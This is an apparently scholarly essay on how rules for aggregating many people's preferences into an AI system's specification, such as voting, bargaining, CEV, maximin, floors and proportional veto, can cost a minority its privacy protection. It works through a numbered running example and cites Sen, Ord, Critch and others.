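Voting theorists developed these rules for elections, where a narrow majority with only a mild preference has reasons to hold back. Persecuting half the population could start a civil war, and an elected government faces courts, rivals and its own officials. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without sacrifice or risk by the majority. Cederborg points out that the lottery solves this problem. If the 49 per cent had a 49 per cent chance of getting their way in full, the majority would give up its mild wish at once. But Bill would regain his advantage if the lottery were brought back.

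The sum rule is one alternative to these two designs. It rejects the persecution by the 51 per cent, and it rejects the hell in Yudkowsky's example as long as the fanatics don't gain more than everyone else loses. But it requires comparing gains and losses between people, and a fanatic with strong enough feelings would be a utility monster. Another alternative is to bargain from the present course of the world. Each of the 49 could then veto the persecution, and Bill could no longer demand something in return for giving up a chance of causing harm, because he would have no such chance. But N's opponents could also veto any new protection, as in the previous section.

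### Threats and sincere wishes

Bill would hurt people even if nobody could pay him to stop. Yudkowsky's numbers likewise apply only to people who want the harm and aren't just saying so as a negotiating tactic. Someone who makes a threat usually doesn't want to carry it out and would much rather take the payment.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The two sides negotiate a price for not carrying out the threat, and any price they agree on leaves both better off than if the threat were carried out. Extortion and trade differ when the parties expect to deal with each other again, or when others are watching, because the response to one threat can affect whether anyone makes another.

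This is why refusing to give in can work against threats. If everyone knows that N never gives in, a person who only wants concessions gains nothing by threatening it. Some of Cederborg's critics argue on similar grounds that a well-designed CEV would not reward people for setting out to hurt others. But a refusal doesn't discourage Bill, who wants the harm for its own sake. If he wins the lottery, he will cause it whether or not anyone has offered him concessions.

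People might also turn a threat into a sincere wish. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups could change their own values, or bind themselves by a commitment, so that they produce things others consider bad unless they are given resources. A procedure that ignored threats but counted every sincere wish would reward a selfish person for becoming a real fanatic before the AI examined their preferences. The AI could try to use the preferences people had before the procedure was announced, but it would need a reliable way to reconstruct them.

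### What threats could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill treat threats as the main danger to their hopes for moral trade. In their example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never been involved.

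Bob is easy to extort because he cares so much about animals. The same threat would not work on someone indifferent to them, and Alice loses little by carrying it out. Strong preferences help a minority under the sum rule, but here they expose it to threats. A minority that would suffer badly from a particular harm is an obvious target. If its members have shown in a vote budget which clauses matter most to them, anyone who sees the ballots will know what to threaten.

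Threats could also take away the one thing N has to trade. In the running example, N can trade its votes on T to M2 for both protections, which are worth 22 to each of its members. Suppose M1 threatens to harm N by some other means unless N stays out of the vote on T. If each member would lose more than 22 from the harm and N believes the threat, N is better off complying. T then passes by 36 to 34, and N gets neither protection. Without the threat, M1 would have had to support P and S to win N over.

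Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue in Forethought that even a small number of executed threats could destroy much of the future's value, because bad things may outweigh good ones or take fewer resources to produce. If a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, as in Yudkowsky's example, using 0.5 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would reduce the value of the future from 1 to 0.495. Using 1 per cent would reduce it to −0.01.

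The loss could be greater on views that limit how much value good things can add to the future but not how much bad things can subtract. If such a view also counts goods and bads separately, extra happiness elsewhere can't make up for the harm once the good has reached its limit. Carrying out a few threats would do much less damage on a view that weighs goods and bads together, limits the total and doesn't give bads much more weight.

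People could lose a lot even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that those with the best moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

The argument is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show how likely such threats are. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the question in depth. Very little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill still conclude that preventing threats deserves serious effort, even if it requires some sacrifices, because carrying out threats would cause a great loss according to most of the moral views they consider. They are not sure that a legal system could prevent threats, since every group would have to find the system acceptable, and groups that expected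 to gain from threats would have a reason to refuse.

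## Why a minority may sell its own protections

N can lose a protection without a hostile vote or a threat. As the section on bargaining explained, N will give up an entrenched P to get S, which moves each of its members from 10 to 12 and each of the others from −4 to −3. The argument for letting the sale stand has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both sides consent to the exchange.
2. Each side knows its own interests.
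3. The exchange harms nobody else.
4. The exchange is therefore an improvement, and the group should allow it.

This argument doesn't compare one person's utility with another's, so even someone who accepts Robbins's objection can use it. It is also hard to dismiss, because with these numbers, blocking the sale would leave all 100 people worse off by their own standards.

### Trades between people who disagree

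In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the general case for such exchanges. He imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, and he eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the change without the deal, but both think it makes the world better.

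Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. Even opponents can trade this way. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Ord also counts vote trading between legislators as moral trade.

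Compromise can also replace a fight for control. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, one that wants to preserve wild ecosystems and one that wants to end the suffering in them. If each group has an even chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, its expected value is 50. If they instead agreed that the second group would remove only the animals the first cares about least, both might get 60 for certain.

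N's sale has the same structure as these deals, although its members may simply want safety and services for themselves. Ord claims only that a trade is better according to the people who make it. Whether it is better overall depends on the premises about knowledge and third parties.

### Sen's paradox

A supporter of rights might reply that P belongs to N regardless of what N would accept in exchange for it. But Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that respecting even a few individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one outcome to another if everyone in it does.

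His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. A liberal society lets each man decide about his own reading, so it must rank nobody reading the book above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. As Econlib explains, the society's preferences therefore run in a circle, with every outcome ranked below another.

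The sale of P fits this pattern exactly if N has the right to decide on P and the others have the right to decide on S.

| Source of the preference | The book | The two clauses |
|---|---|---|
| One side's right | Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it | P alone is better than neither clause |
| The other side's right | Nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it | Neither clause is better than S alone |
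| Everyone's agreement | Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it | S alone is better than P alone |

If each side uses its right, N keeps P and the others refuse S, although everyone would prefer S alone. A group therefore has to either let people give up their rights or accept an outcome that nobody likes best. According to the economist Kotaro Suzumura, Sen's result led to a huge literature, and some early replies denied that it mattered.

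### Waiving and exchanging rights

In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a solution in which a person waives a right when using it would lead others to respond in ways that leave that person no better off. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore waives his right and reads the book.

With the two clauses, both sides waive something. N does not insist on P after getting S, because the others would then withdraw S and each member of N would have 10 instead of 12. The others do not insist on having neither clause, because N would then restore P and each of the others would have −4 instead of −3. S alone is the only unbeaten outcome. Gibbard's rule derives these waivers from people's preferences, so an AI that applied it could remove P without asking N.

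An exchange of rights requires more explicit agreement. *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (Harel and Nitzan, 1987) lets people exchange rights according to how strongly they feel. Suppose N controls P and the others control S. Each member of N cares more about S than about P, by 12 to 10, and each of the others cares more about P than about S, by 4 to 3. If they swap, N adopts S and the others reject P. Each comparison is within one person, so no common unit is needed.

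Their answer is attractive because it treats rights as benefiting the people who hold them. Whether each person gains from a swap depends on the strength of their preferences, and anyone who wouldn't gain can keep the right. A later paper on the impossibility of generalising their resolution suggests it is less secure beyond the cases they solved.

Sen worried that the Pareto principle could justify an illiberal result. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) attributes the men's agreement to the strength of their preferences. Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book. Such meddling is much of what makes the example uncomfortable, and N isn't meddling when it asks for services. The buyers may be meddling if they want P removed so that they can find and harass members of N. In that case, it is better to object to what the buyers want than to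 N's freedom to sell.

### Selling from need

The first premise, that N consents, is true only because S depends on negotiation. When both clauses are entrenched, N refuses every offer for P. So N sells P because it needs services, much as someone might accept dangerous work to pay for medicine.

Need alone doesn't show that N should keep P. If the group forbade the sale and changed nothing else, each member of N would have 10 instead of 12. The critic is really objecting to the default outcome, which leaves N without S. A group that wants to help should add S to that outcome rather than forbid the sale, which is N's best available option.

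This defence is strong when the others' offer is fixed, but weaker when the possibility of a sale affects what they offer. Suppose each of the 70 would gain 1 from S instead of losing 3. If N could not sell P, the 70 would adopt S anyway, and each member of N would have 22. But if P is for sale, the 70 can pretend to oppose S and demand P in return for adopting it.

| If each of the others gains 1 from S | Each member of N | Each of the others |
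|---|---:|---:|
| N can't sell P, and the others adopt S | +22 | −3 |
| The others withhold S until N sells P | +12 | +1 |

N still prefers the deal to keeping P alone, which gives each member 10 units. But each member is 10 units worse off than if N had not been free to sell. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal, and N has to trust that the others wouldn't have adopted S without one. Contracts can't enforce this kind of trust, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

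Ord also admits that trade can reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that if people strongly believed that such offers made things worse overall, they would stop making them. This reply works for N only if its members can jointly refuse to sell. Once the others have withheld S, each member gains 2 by selling, so a promise never to sell is hard to believe. A rule against selling P would make the promise credible. The law already has a similar rule against selling one's organs, as Porat and Sugarman (2019) point out in *Limited Inalienability Rules*.

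People sometimes refuse such bargains even when no rule forbids them. Tomasik notes that offering money for something sacred can make people less willing to compromise, while offering another sacred value may persuade them. A member of N might therefore refuse any amount of money for her safety but give it up in exchange for medical care for her children. This makes S a particularly effective offer in exchange for P.

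### Ten members who lose everything

So far every member of N has had the same preferences. Suppose instead that 10 members value P at 30 and S at 0, because they are in serious danger but don't need the services. The other 20 value P at 0 and S at 18. The averages are still 10 for P and 12 for S, so the calculation for an average member doesn't change.

| People | Value with P alone | Value with S alone | Effect of the sale on each |
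|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 members in danger | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| 20 members who need services | 0 | +18 | +18 |
| 70 others | −4 | −3 | +1 |

If N decides by majority, it sells P by 20 votes to 10. A leader who maximised the total utility of N's members would also sell, because the 20 gain 360 and the 10 lose 300. Although N's procedure approves the sale, a third of its members do not consent to it, so a majority has again removed a smaller group's protection, this time inside N.

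One reply is that the 20 could compensate the 10. If they could transfer utility directly, each of the 20 could give up 15 units, which would provide 30 for each of the 10. The 20 would still keep 3 units each, and nobody would be worse off. But this supports the sale only if the 20 actually pay, because the possibility of payment doesn't protect the 10. Payment may also be a poor substitute for physical safety, and there may be no usable form of money or services worth 30 units to the 10.

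N could instead require every member's consent. The 10, who have a lot to lose, would then block the sale, but the 20 would each miss out on a gain of 18 units. A single member could also block a sale that helped everyone else, or demand a large payment for agreeing.

For a protection like P, letting each member waive it separately would be either dangerous for those who keep it or worth little to the majority, though it may seem fairer. If the AI refused to answer only about the 10 who kept P, each refusal would identify one of them. The AI could avoid this by refusing to say whether anyone belongs to N unless that person had waived P. But it would then refuse questions about 80 of the 100 people, and the majority would have much less reason to offer S.

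### Misjudged risks and low expectations

N's decision to sell also depends on how accurately its members judge their danger. Suppose being identified would harm a member by 100 units, and members think removing P would raise the chance of being identified by 10 percentage points. P is then worth 10 units. If the true increase is 15 points, P is worth 15, and a member who sells it for S loses 3 units instead of gaining 2. Selling causes a loss whenever the true increase is above 12 points, so members who underestimate it by just over 2 points will sell by mistake. Few people can judge an unfamiliar risk that precisely, especially when it depends on what an AI system will be able to find out in ten years.

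People may also have learned to expect little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what a person can get. Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Members of N who have never been safe might value P at only 10, although they would value it at 20 after living with it for a few years. Their choices between lotteries would accurately reveal their present preferences but poorly measure what they stood to lose.

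But outsiders may judge N's interests even worse than N does, as Harsanyi warned. A majority that claimed to know N's real interests could also use that claim to overrule N on anything. N could also be overestimating the danger. If removing P raised it by only 8 points, the protection would be worth 8, and N would have an even better reason to sell.

This reply shows that a group shouldn't ignore N's choice whenever it suspects a mistake, but not that every choice deserves equal trust. N's members know better than anyone how badly they need services today, but they have no such advantage in predicting what a future AI system will be able to do. Its developer may understand that much better. If the buyer has information that would change the seller's decision, the sale is weak evidence that both sides gain. The developer could disclose what it knows before N decides, which would improve the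 choice and still leave it to N.

### People and animals outside the talks

The third premise is that nobody else is harmed, but the sale can harm future members of N. Suppose 30 people later join the group, through birth or conversion. By then, better technology has reduced the value of S to 5 for each of them, while P is still worth 10. The original 30 members gained 60 units in total from the sale, but the later members lose 150.

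A defender of the sale can point out that refusing to sell also affects future members. If they needed services more than safety, the original members would have harmed them by keeping P. Every generation makes some choices for the next, and nobody can ask people who don't yet exist. This is a fair reply when later members can reopen the question, but it gives much less support to a sale that binds them.

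Ord accepts that a trade can make things worse by the standards of people who took no part in it. He thinks such harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits overall if people of all views trade enough, partly because many trades also help outsiders. That may be true of outsiders who can trade, but animals can't, and digital minds (computer programs with experiences of their own) couldn't either if nobody gave them a voice.

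These beings depend on people who care about them. Suppose an advocate places a value of 10 on a clause that protects farm animals, and someone offers her a service worth 12 to her in return for giving up the clause. She gains 2 by her own preferences, just as a member of N does by selling P. But the member of N gives up her own safety, while the advocate gives up the animals' safety, and their loss counts only as far as she cares about it.

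CEV raises the same problem on a larger scale if it extrapolates only what humans want. Critics of this version compare it to an AI that extrapolated only what men want. On reflection, men might want to treat women well, but women would still have good reason to object. The critics argue that animals and digital minds have even more reason to worry, because people tend to care less about beings that are less like them, and humans already cause enormous suffering to animals for small benefits such as taste. The critics want the AI to give direct weight to the interests of all sentient beings.

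Supporters of human-only CEV reply that people's extrapolated wishes would give animals whatever weight they deserve. This is a prediction about human reflection, and if it is wrong, animals bear nearly all the loss. Some supporters also argue that people would struggle to justify building an AI that cared more about animals than they do. This argument could matter a great deal in practice, since a proposal that most people reject may never take effect.

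A delegate who represented only the animals' interests would be safer for them than an advocate with interests of her own, because the delegate would have no reason to trade the animals' protection for services to humans. The delegate could still trade one protection for another, and someone would have to decide what the animals would prefer.

### A sale that nobody can undo

Victoria and Paul can each end their deal at any time. If Victoria stops donating, Paul can eat meat again, and neither has lost much. N can't leave its deal so easily, because restoring P doesn't make leaked information secret again. But the others provide S over time and can stop.

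Suppose the values of 10 and 12 cover ten years, and S provides 1.2 units a year. If N's members lose the full value of P in the first year, S has to last eight years and four months for them to break even. If the others cancel S after five years, each member will have given up 10 units and received 6.

Ord discusses several ways to make people keep such promises, including checking on each other and putting money in escrow, where a third party holds it and the side that breaks the deal forfeits it. Before giving up P, N could ask the group to entrench S, which would be a good safeguard against the others cheating. An AI system with values that are hard to revise might even help, because S would then be as permanent as P's removal.

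Permanence is still a danger if N's needs change or its members find that they misjudged the risk. It also makes the timing of a deal more important. Tomasik argues that a deal between competing groups reflects their power, so a small movement that expects to grow should be careful about early compromises that give it too little. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Waiting can also backfire. Groupon refused 5.75 billion dollars from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later. If N expects to win S without a deal in a few years, a permanent sale of P gives up a lot just to get S sooner.

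Nobody knows how permanent an advanced AI's values would be. Developers now revise their models' rules regularly, so removing P from a current specification need not be permanent. Tomasik also doubts that a bargain could last forever, because preserving the goals of a complex system that learns and changes seems very difficult. This should not reassure N much, since the system might drift away from S while the information about N's members remained public.

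### Betting a protection away

N can also lose its protections by making a bet. People who expect different outcomes can each think a bet favours them, and an AI system that acts for both can settle it by changing how much weight it gives each side.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties who build one AI to act for them both. The parties have different values and also different beliefs about what the AI will observe. Critch asks which policies are efficient, in the sense that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by its own beliefs. He proves that at every step such a policy must maximise

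(w₁ × p₁ × party 1's expected utility) + (w₂ × p₂ × party 2's expected utility).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting weights, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities, under each party's beliefs, of everything the AI has observed so far, given its actions. The AI uses each party's own beliefs to calculate that party's expected utility. If one party's beliefs fit the observations better, its values gain weight. If the two have the same beliefs, p₁ and p₂ are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights.

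The proof has two main steps. First, the parties can choose between policies by lottery, so any efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Second, that sum equals the expected utility of one imaginary decision-maker who is unsure which party to follow. This decision-maker assigns probability w₁ to party 1 being right about the world and its values being the ones to serve, and probability w₂ to the same for party 2. The decision-maker updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, so the party that predicted the evidence better gains influence over what the AI does as well as what it expects.

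In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake equally gives each of them 20 units. If they instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units.

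If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for sharing it. Critch shows that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them, by that person's own estimate. Neither of them cares about the colour of the cake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to two people who bet 100 dollars on the year Michael Jackson was born and care about the answer only because they have bet on it.

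N could therefore lose P because of a prediction that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose N and the others begin with equal weight per unit of utility, and the AI decides on the clauses again each year. In each of the first two years, N gave a probability of 60 per cent to what the AI then observed, and the others gave it 90 per cent. N's weight relative to the others falls by a third each year.

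| Years of observations | Weight of each unit of N's utility | P needs more than 0.93 | S needs more than 0.58 |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Adopted | Adopted |
| 1 | 0.67 | Rejected | Adopted |
| 2 | 0.44 | Rejected | Rejected |

N would need a starting weight of about 54 to keep P through ten such years. N might still accept the arrangement at first, because it thinks the others are too confident. It puts the yearly chance of a certain event at 40 per cent, while the others put it at only 10 per cent, and that event would multiply N's relative weight by four. If the AI will make many other decisions, N can reasonably hope to gain from this extra influence.

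A defender of the bet can say that N took a fair chance and lost. Refusing such bets also has a downside, since Alice and Bob each expect 7 units less from sharing the cake than from betting on it. But they can't both be right about the colour. If the true chance of red is r, Alice gets 30r on average and Bob gets 30 × (1 − r). Their total is always 30, compared with 40 if they share. If r is between one third and two thirds, both do worse on average than if they shared. They agree to bet because each trusts their own predictions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a real improvement than an agreement between two people to swap things they want.

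Critch's theorem requires a group to make such a bet only if the group insists on a policy that is efficient by everyone's own beliefs. Critch notes that an efficient policy can still be unfair, because it can serve one party and ignore the other. His result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but in a real negotiation they might misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

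The formula compares predictions given what the AI has done, so N wouldn't unfairly lose weight for predicting attacks that P then prevented, as long as its prediction took P into account. But the side that predicts better gains weight, and a poor minority may have less data and fewer experts than a majority with close ties to the developer. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in return for another's information, in which case N would give up some influence to avoid losing more.

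## Rules that keep protections out of votes and bargains

N can lose P in a vote, a sale or a bet. Some rules would prevent these losses, mostly by making it easier to block an action than to start one. Other rules guarantee each person or group a minimum result without specifying how they get it. In the running example, the blocking rules tend to save P and the guarantees tend to save S.

### Entrenchment

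The simplest way to entrench a clause is to require more than a bare majority to remove it. A two-thirds rule would not save P, because removal would take 67 votes and P has 70 opponents. A three-quarters rule would save it but leave a group of 20 unprotected. Such rules also favour whatever is already in the specification. If P isn't there yet and adding a clause takes 75 votes, N must find 45 supporters among people who would lose from it.

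A group can instead require N's consent, which protects a minority of any size. The group must then decide whether N may sell that consent. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways to protect something a person is entitled to.

| Rule | How others can remove P | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | They offer a price that N accepts | N sells P for S |
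| Liability rule | They pay compensation that a third party sets | Depends on the amount |
| Inalienability | They can't, even if N agrees | N keeps P and doesn't get S |

Suppose the 70 could remove P by compensating N in units of utility. If an assessor set the compensation at 10 units for each member of N, the 70 would have to give up 300 units to gain 280, so they would keep P. At 9 units each, they would give up 270 and remove P, and each member of N would lose a net 1 unit. The liability rule therefore matches the sum rule when the assessor is accurate, but it makes N's safety depend on an outsider's estimate.

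The main objection to inalienability is that it prevents a sale that both sides want. But as the previous section showed, a ban leaves each member of N 10 units better off if the others are only pretending to oppose S, and 2 units worse off if the opposition is sincere. The ban therefore helps N on average if the chance that the others are pretending is more than one in six. N could reasonably want the ban in advance, even though its members might regret it later.

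An entrenchment rule must also apply to itself, or 51 people could repeal the rule and then remove P. Voting rules also don't bind a developer that can rewrite the specification without a vote.

### Making it easier to block than to act

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has a built-in form of entrenchment, because Yudkowsky wanted it to require less agreement to block an action than to take one. He also wanted doubts about people's extrapolated wishes to weaken wishes of the form "do this" much faster than wishes of the form "don't do that".

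In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. If the prediction is wrong, preserving some cheesecake does much less damage than reorganising everyone's life around it.

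Yudkowsky gives no thresholds, so suppose strong opposition from 25 per cent of people can stop the AI from doing something, and the AI takes up a new task only with 75 per cent support. N's 30 members can then stop the AI from helping to identify them, which has the same effect as P. S has 30 supporters and T has 36, so both fail. The total gain is 20 units, compared with 194 under the sum rule.

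The same threshold would let 25 people who despised N's religion stop the AI from helping anyone practise it. Yudkowsky's version partly guards against this, because the AI needs more agreement to rule out a broad range of futures than a narrow one. Refusing to identify people is arguably narrower than refusing all help with a religion. But someone must decide how to measure breadth, and a hostile group could target one ritual at a time.

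The asymmetry also gives little protection against dangers the AI doesn't cause. If someone tracks down members of N with other tools, protecting them requires the AI to act, and 30 per cent support wouldn't be enough for that. When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Calling a programmer is safer than guessing, but it could return the decision about N to a few developers.

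### Leaving nobody worse off

A stricter rule allows only Pareto improvements, changes that benefit someone and leave nobody worse off than a chosen default. If the default is to have no clauses, the group adopts nothing, as it would in bargaining.

One proposal would repair parliamentary CEV by letting delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. They would still bargain from the random-dictator default, which rewards people who want to hurt others, but they could not vote for a hell, because it would be worse for the people in it.

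*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that this leaves the delegates with nothing to vote on, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI did would make things worse for someone, and so would doing nothing. For example, suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that having no AI is better than having one that neglects this duty. Dave is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. If the default is having no AI, an AI that punishes Dave is worse for him than the default, and one that spares him is worse for Bob.

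A critic replies that most fanatics can be compensated. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have a machine that can make 20 cakes. The fanatic counts each cake that a heretic gets as a loss of one cake to himself. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and everyone is better off. Cederborg's argument therefore depends on someone like Bob, whom no number of cakes would compensate.

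The chance that such a person exists depends on how much reflection changes people. If one person in a billion would reject every option, independently of everyone else, the chance of at least one such person among 8 billion would be about 99.97 per cent. If reflection made such people a thousand times rarer, the chance would fall to 0.8 per cent. Nobody can estimate these rates with any confidence, but a rule that one unusual person can disable is a fragile basis for an AI's goal.

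Relaxing the rule doesn't help N. If the rule allowed changes that left as many as 30 per cent of people worse off, the other 70 per cent could do anything they liked to N. A limit of 29 per cent would prevent that, but it would also rule out P, which makes 70 per cent of people worse off.

### A say over aims that concern oneself

Cederborg recommends a different condition, that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He considers the position of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over an AI project. A very capable AI would be good at getting around constraints on how it treats Steve, so Steve's safety depends mainly on what the AI aims to do to him.

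Cederborg argues that his condition is incompatible with building an AI that does what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he doesn't. They all care equally strongly, the change has no side effects, and nobody has views about personal autonomy. Doing what the group wants means changing Dave, but the condition requires the AI to leave him alone, so no design can do both.

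This argument depends on what counts as a group's wish. Under a bargaining rule that requires everyone's consent, Dave could refuse, and many people would still call the result a group decision. This objection doesn't affect Cederborg's broader point that a group is a different kind of thing from its members, just as a person is different from his cells. An AI can kill every cell in Gregg's body and still serve him perfectly if he wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind.

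If the condition gave each member of N a veto over any aim of identifying her, P would stand. It would also protect the 10 members in danger from the 20 who would rather sell. S would still fail, because a veto over what the AI does to someone doesn't entitle her to its help. But the condition leaves several things undefined:

- **Which preferences are about a person.** A rule to identify members of N clearly is. A rule to answer every factual question doesn't mention N, but it would expose its members just as much.
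- **How much influence is meaningful.** A veto would secure P, but one vote in 100 would not.
- **What happens when an aim concerns two people.** A man may want help finding his sister when she doesn't want him to find her.
- **Whether people can sell their influence.** If they can, N may again trade P for S.

Cederborg accepts that it will sometimes be unclear whether a design meets the condition, and he claims only that the condition is necessary for safety, not sufficient. The condition also covers only preferences about Steve himself. If Steve cares most about animals, an AI could hurt him badly by hurting them, and the animals would have no comparable influence unless someone represented them.

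### Helping the worst-off and setting floors

Maximin rules choose the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues applied this idea to training language models. They estimated a separate reward model for each of several groups of raters, then trained the language model to raise the lowest average reward among the groups.

For N, the result depends on how well off its members are to begin with. Suppose everyone else starts at the same level.

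| How far each member of N starts below everyone else | Clauses that maximin adopts |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 units | None |
| Between 3 and 19 units | S |
| More than 19 units | P and S |

Maximin therefore strongly protects a minority that already lives in danger or poverty, but it gives no protection to a prosperous minority, however much that group stands to lose.

Maximin requires comparisons of how well off people are, which ordinary training data can't support. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 units to every rater and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Maximin selects the first answer. But if each rater makes a single comparison, the votes split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared which answer won.

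Later methods change how developers represent disagreement or what developers guarantee. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' overall split, without first sorting the raters into groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues add a floor for each person or group to the sum rule. Setting the floor as high as everyone can meet at once gives the maximin result. They prove that the best model under any set of floors also maximises a weighted sum, which gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor.

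A floor for N could require the group to adopt P when the sum rule would reject it. If P were worth 9 to each member of N instead of 10, the sum rule would adopt only S and T, leaving each member of N with 12. A floor of 13 would force the group to adopt P as well, lowering the group's total utility by 10 units. This has the same effect as counting each unit of N's utility as about 1.04 units of anyone else's.

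But a floor for everyone also protects N's opponents. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest guaranteeing that nobody does worse than under a model that chooses at random. In the original example, each member of M2 would get −9.5 on average if a coin decided each clause, compared with −19 if the group adopted all three. The best policy that respects everyone's floor always includes S, includes T half the time and includes P only one time in eight, which makes P almost useless. The total falls from 194 to 164.5.

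Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without floors, some people did worse than they would have under random choices. Floors prevented losses beyond a chosen limit, but stricter limits lowered average utility more. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences could be accommodated only at a large loss to everyone else.

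These results rely on reducing each answer to 15 features. Floors also give considerable power to whoever sets them. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that developers already have such power when they choose whose feedback to collect, and that floors make its effects easier to see and contest.

### A proportional share of the decisions

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2017), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, studied how to divide influence fairly over several public questions. They define a person's proportional share as 1/n of the utility she would get if she decided every question herself, where n is the number of people. A member of N would get 22 if she decided everything, so her share in a group of 100 is 0.22. If N counts as a bloc with 30 per cent of the influence, each member's share is 6.6.

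No rule can always give everyone their full share. If we measure utilities from each person's worst possible specification, the blocs' shares are 6.84 for M1, 6.46 for M2 and 6.6 for N, and none of the eight specifications gives all three blocs their shares. Conitzer and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee, that each person would reach her share if at most one decision changed in her favour. The rule that maximises the product of everyone's utilities always meets this guarantee.

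In the example, only four specifications leave nobody with zero.

| Clauses adopted | Each member of M1 | Each member of M2 | Each member of N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| P and T | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| S | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| S and T | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The product rule picks S and T. The product for S and T is 16 times the product for S alone, because M1 has two more members than M2. The total gain is 174, only 20 less than under the sum rule, but N still loses P.

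Under the guarantee, N can get even less than this. Majority voting adopts only T and gives N nothing, yet it passes the test even with N's larger share of 6.6, because adding S would take each member to 12.

Proportional veto, an older voting principle, gives a stronger guarantee. It lets a group rule out a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the population. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts it to choosing an AI system's behaviour. Under the standard formula, each of the three blocs can rule out its two worst of the eight specifications. N rules out the two with neither protection, M1 rules out P alone and P with S, and M2 rules out P with T and all three clauses. The remaining options are S alone and S with T.

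N is therefore certain to get a protection, but not the one that keeps its members safe. A defender can say this is fair, because N values S more and every other group must give something up too. That reply is convincing if P and S are both benefits that people may trade, but much less so if nobody should have to use a limited share of influence to be safe from violence.

### Letting users or communities choose

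A group can leave some choices to its members. If T concerned only how a person's own assistant behaved, M1's members could switch it on and M2's could leave it off. The total gain from T would then be 432 units, compared with 24 if the group adopted it for everyone.

Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's preferences from a few choices and adjust a shared model to fit them. Some researchers want to limit personalisation, mainly because it could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. This concern is reasonable for political information, but it gives little reason to make everyone use the same tone or format.

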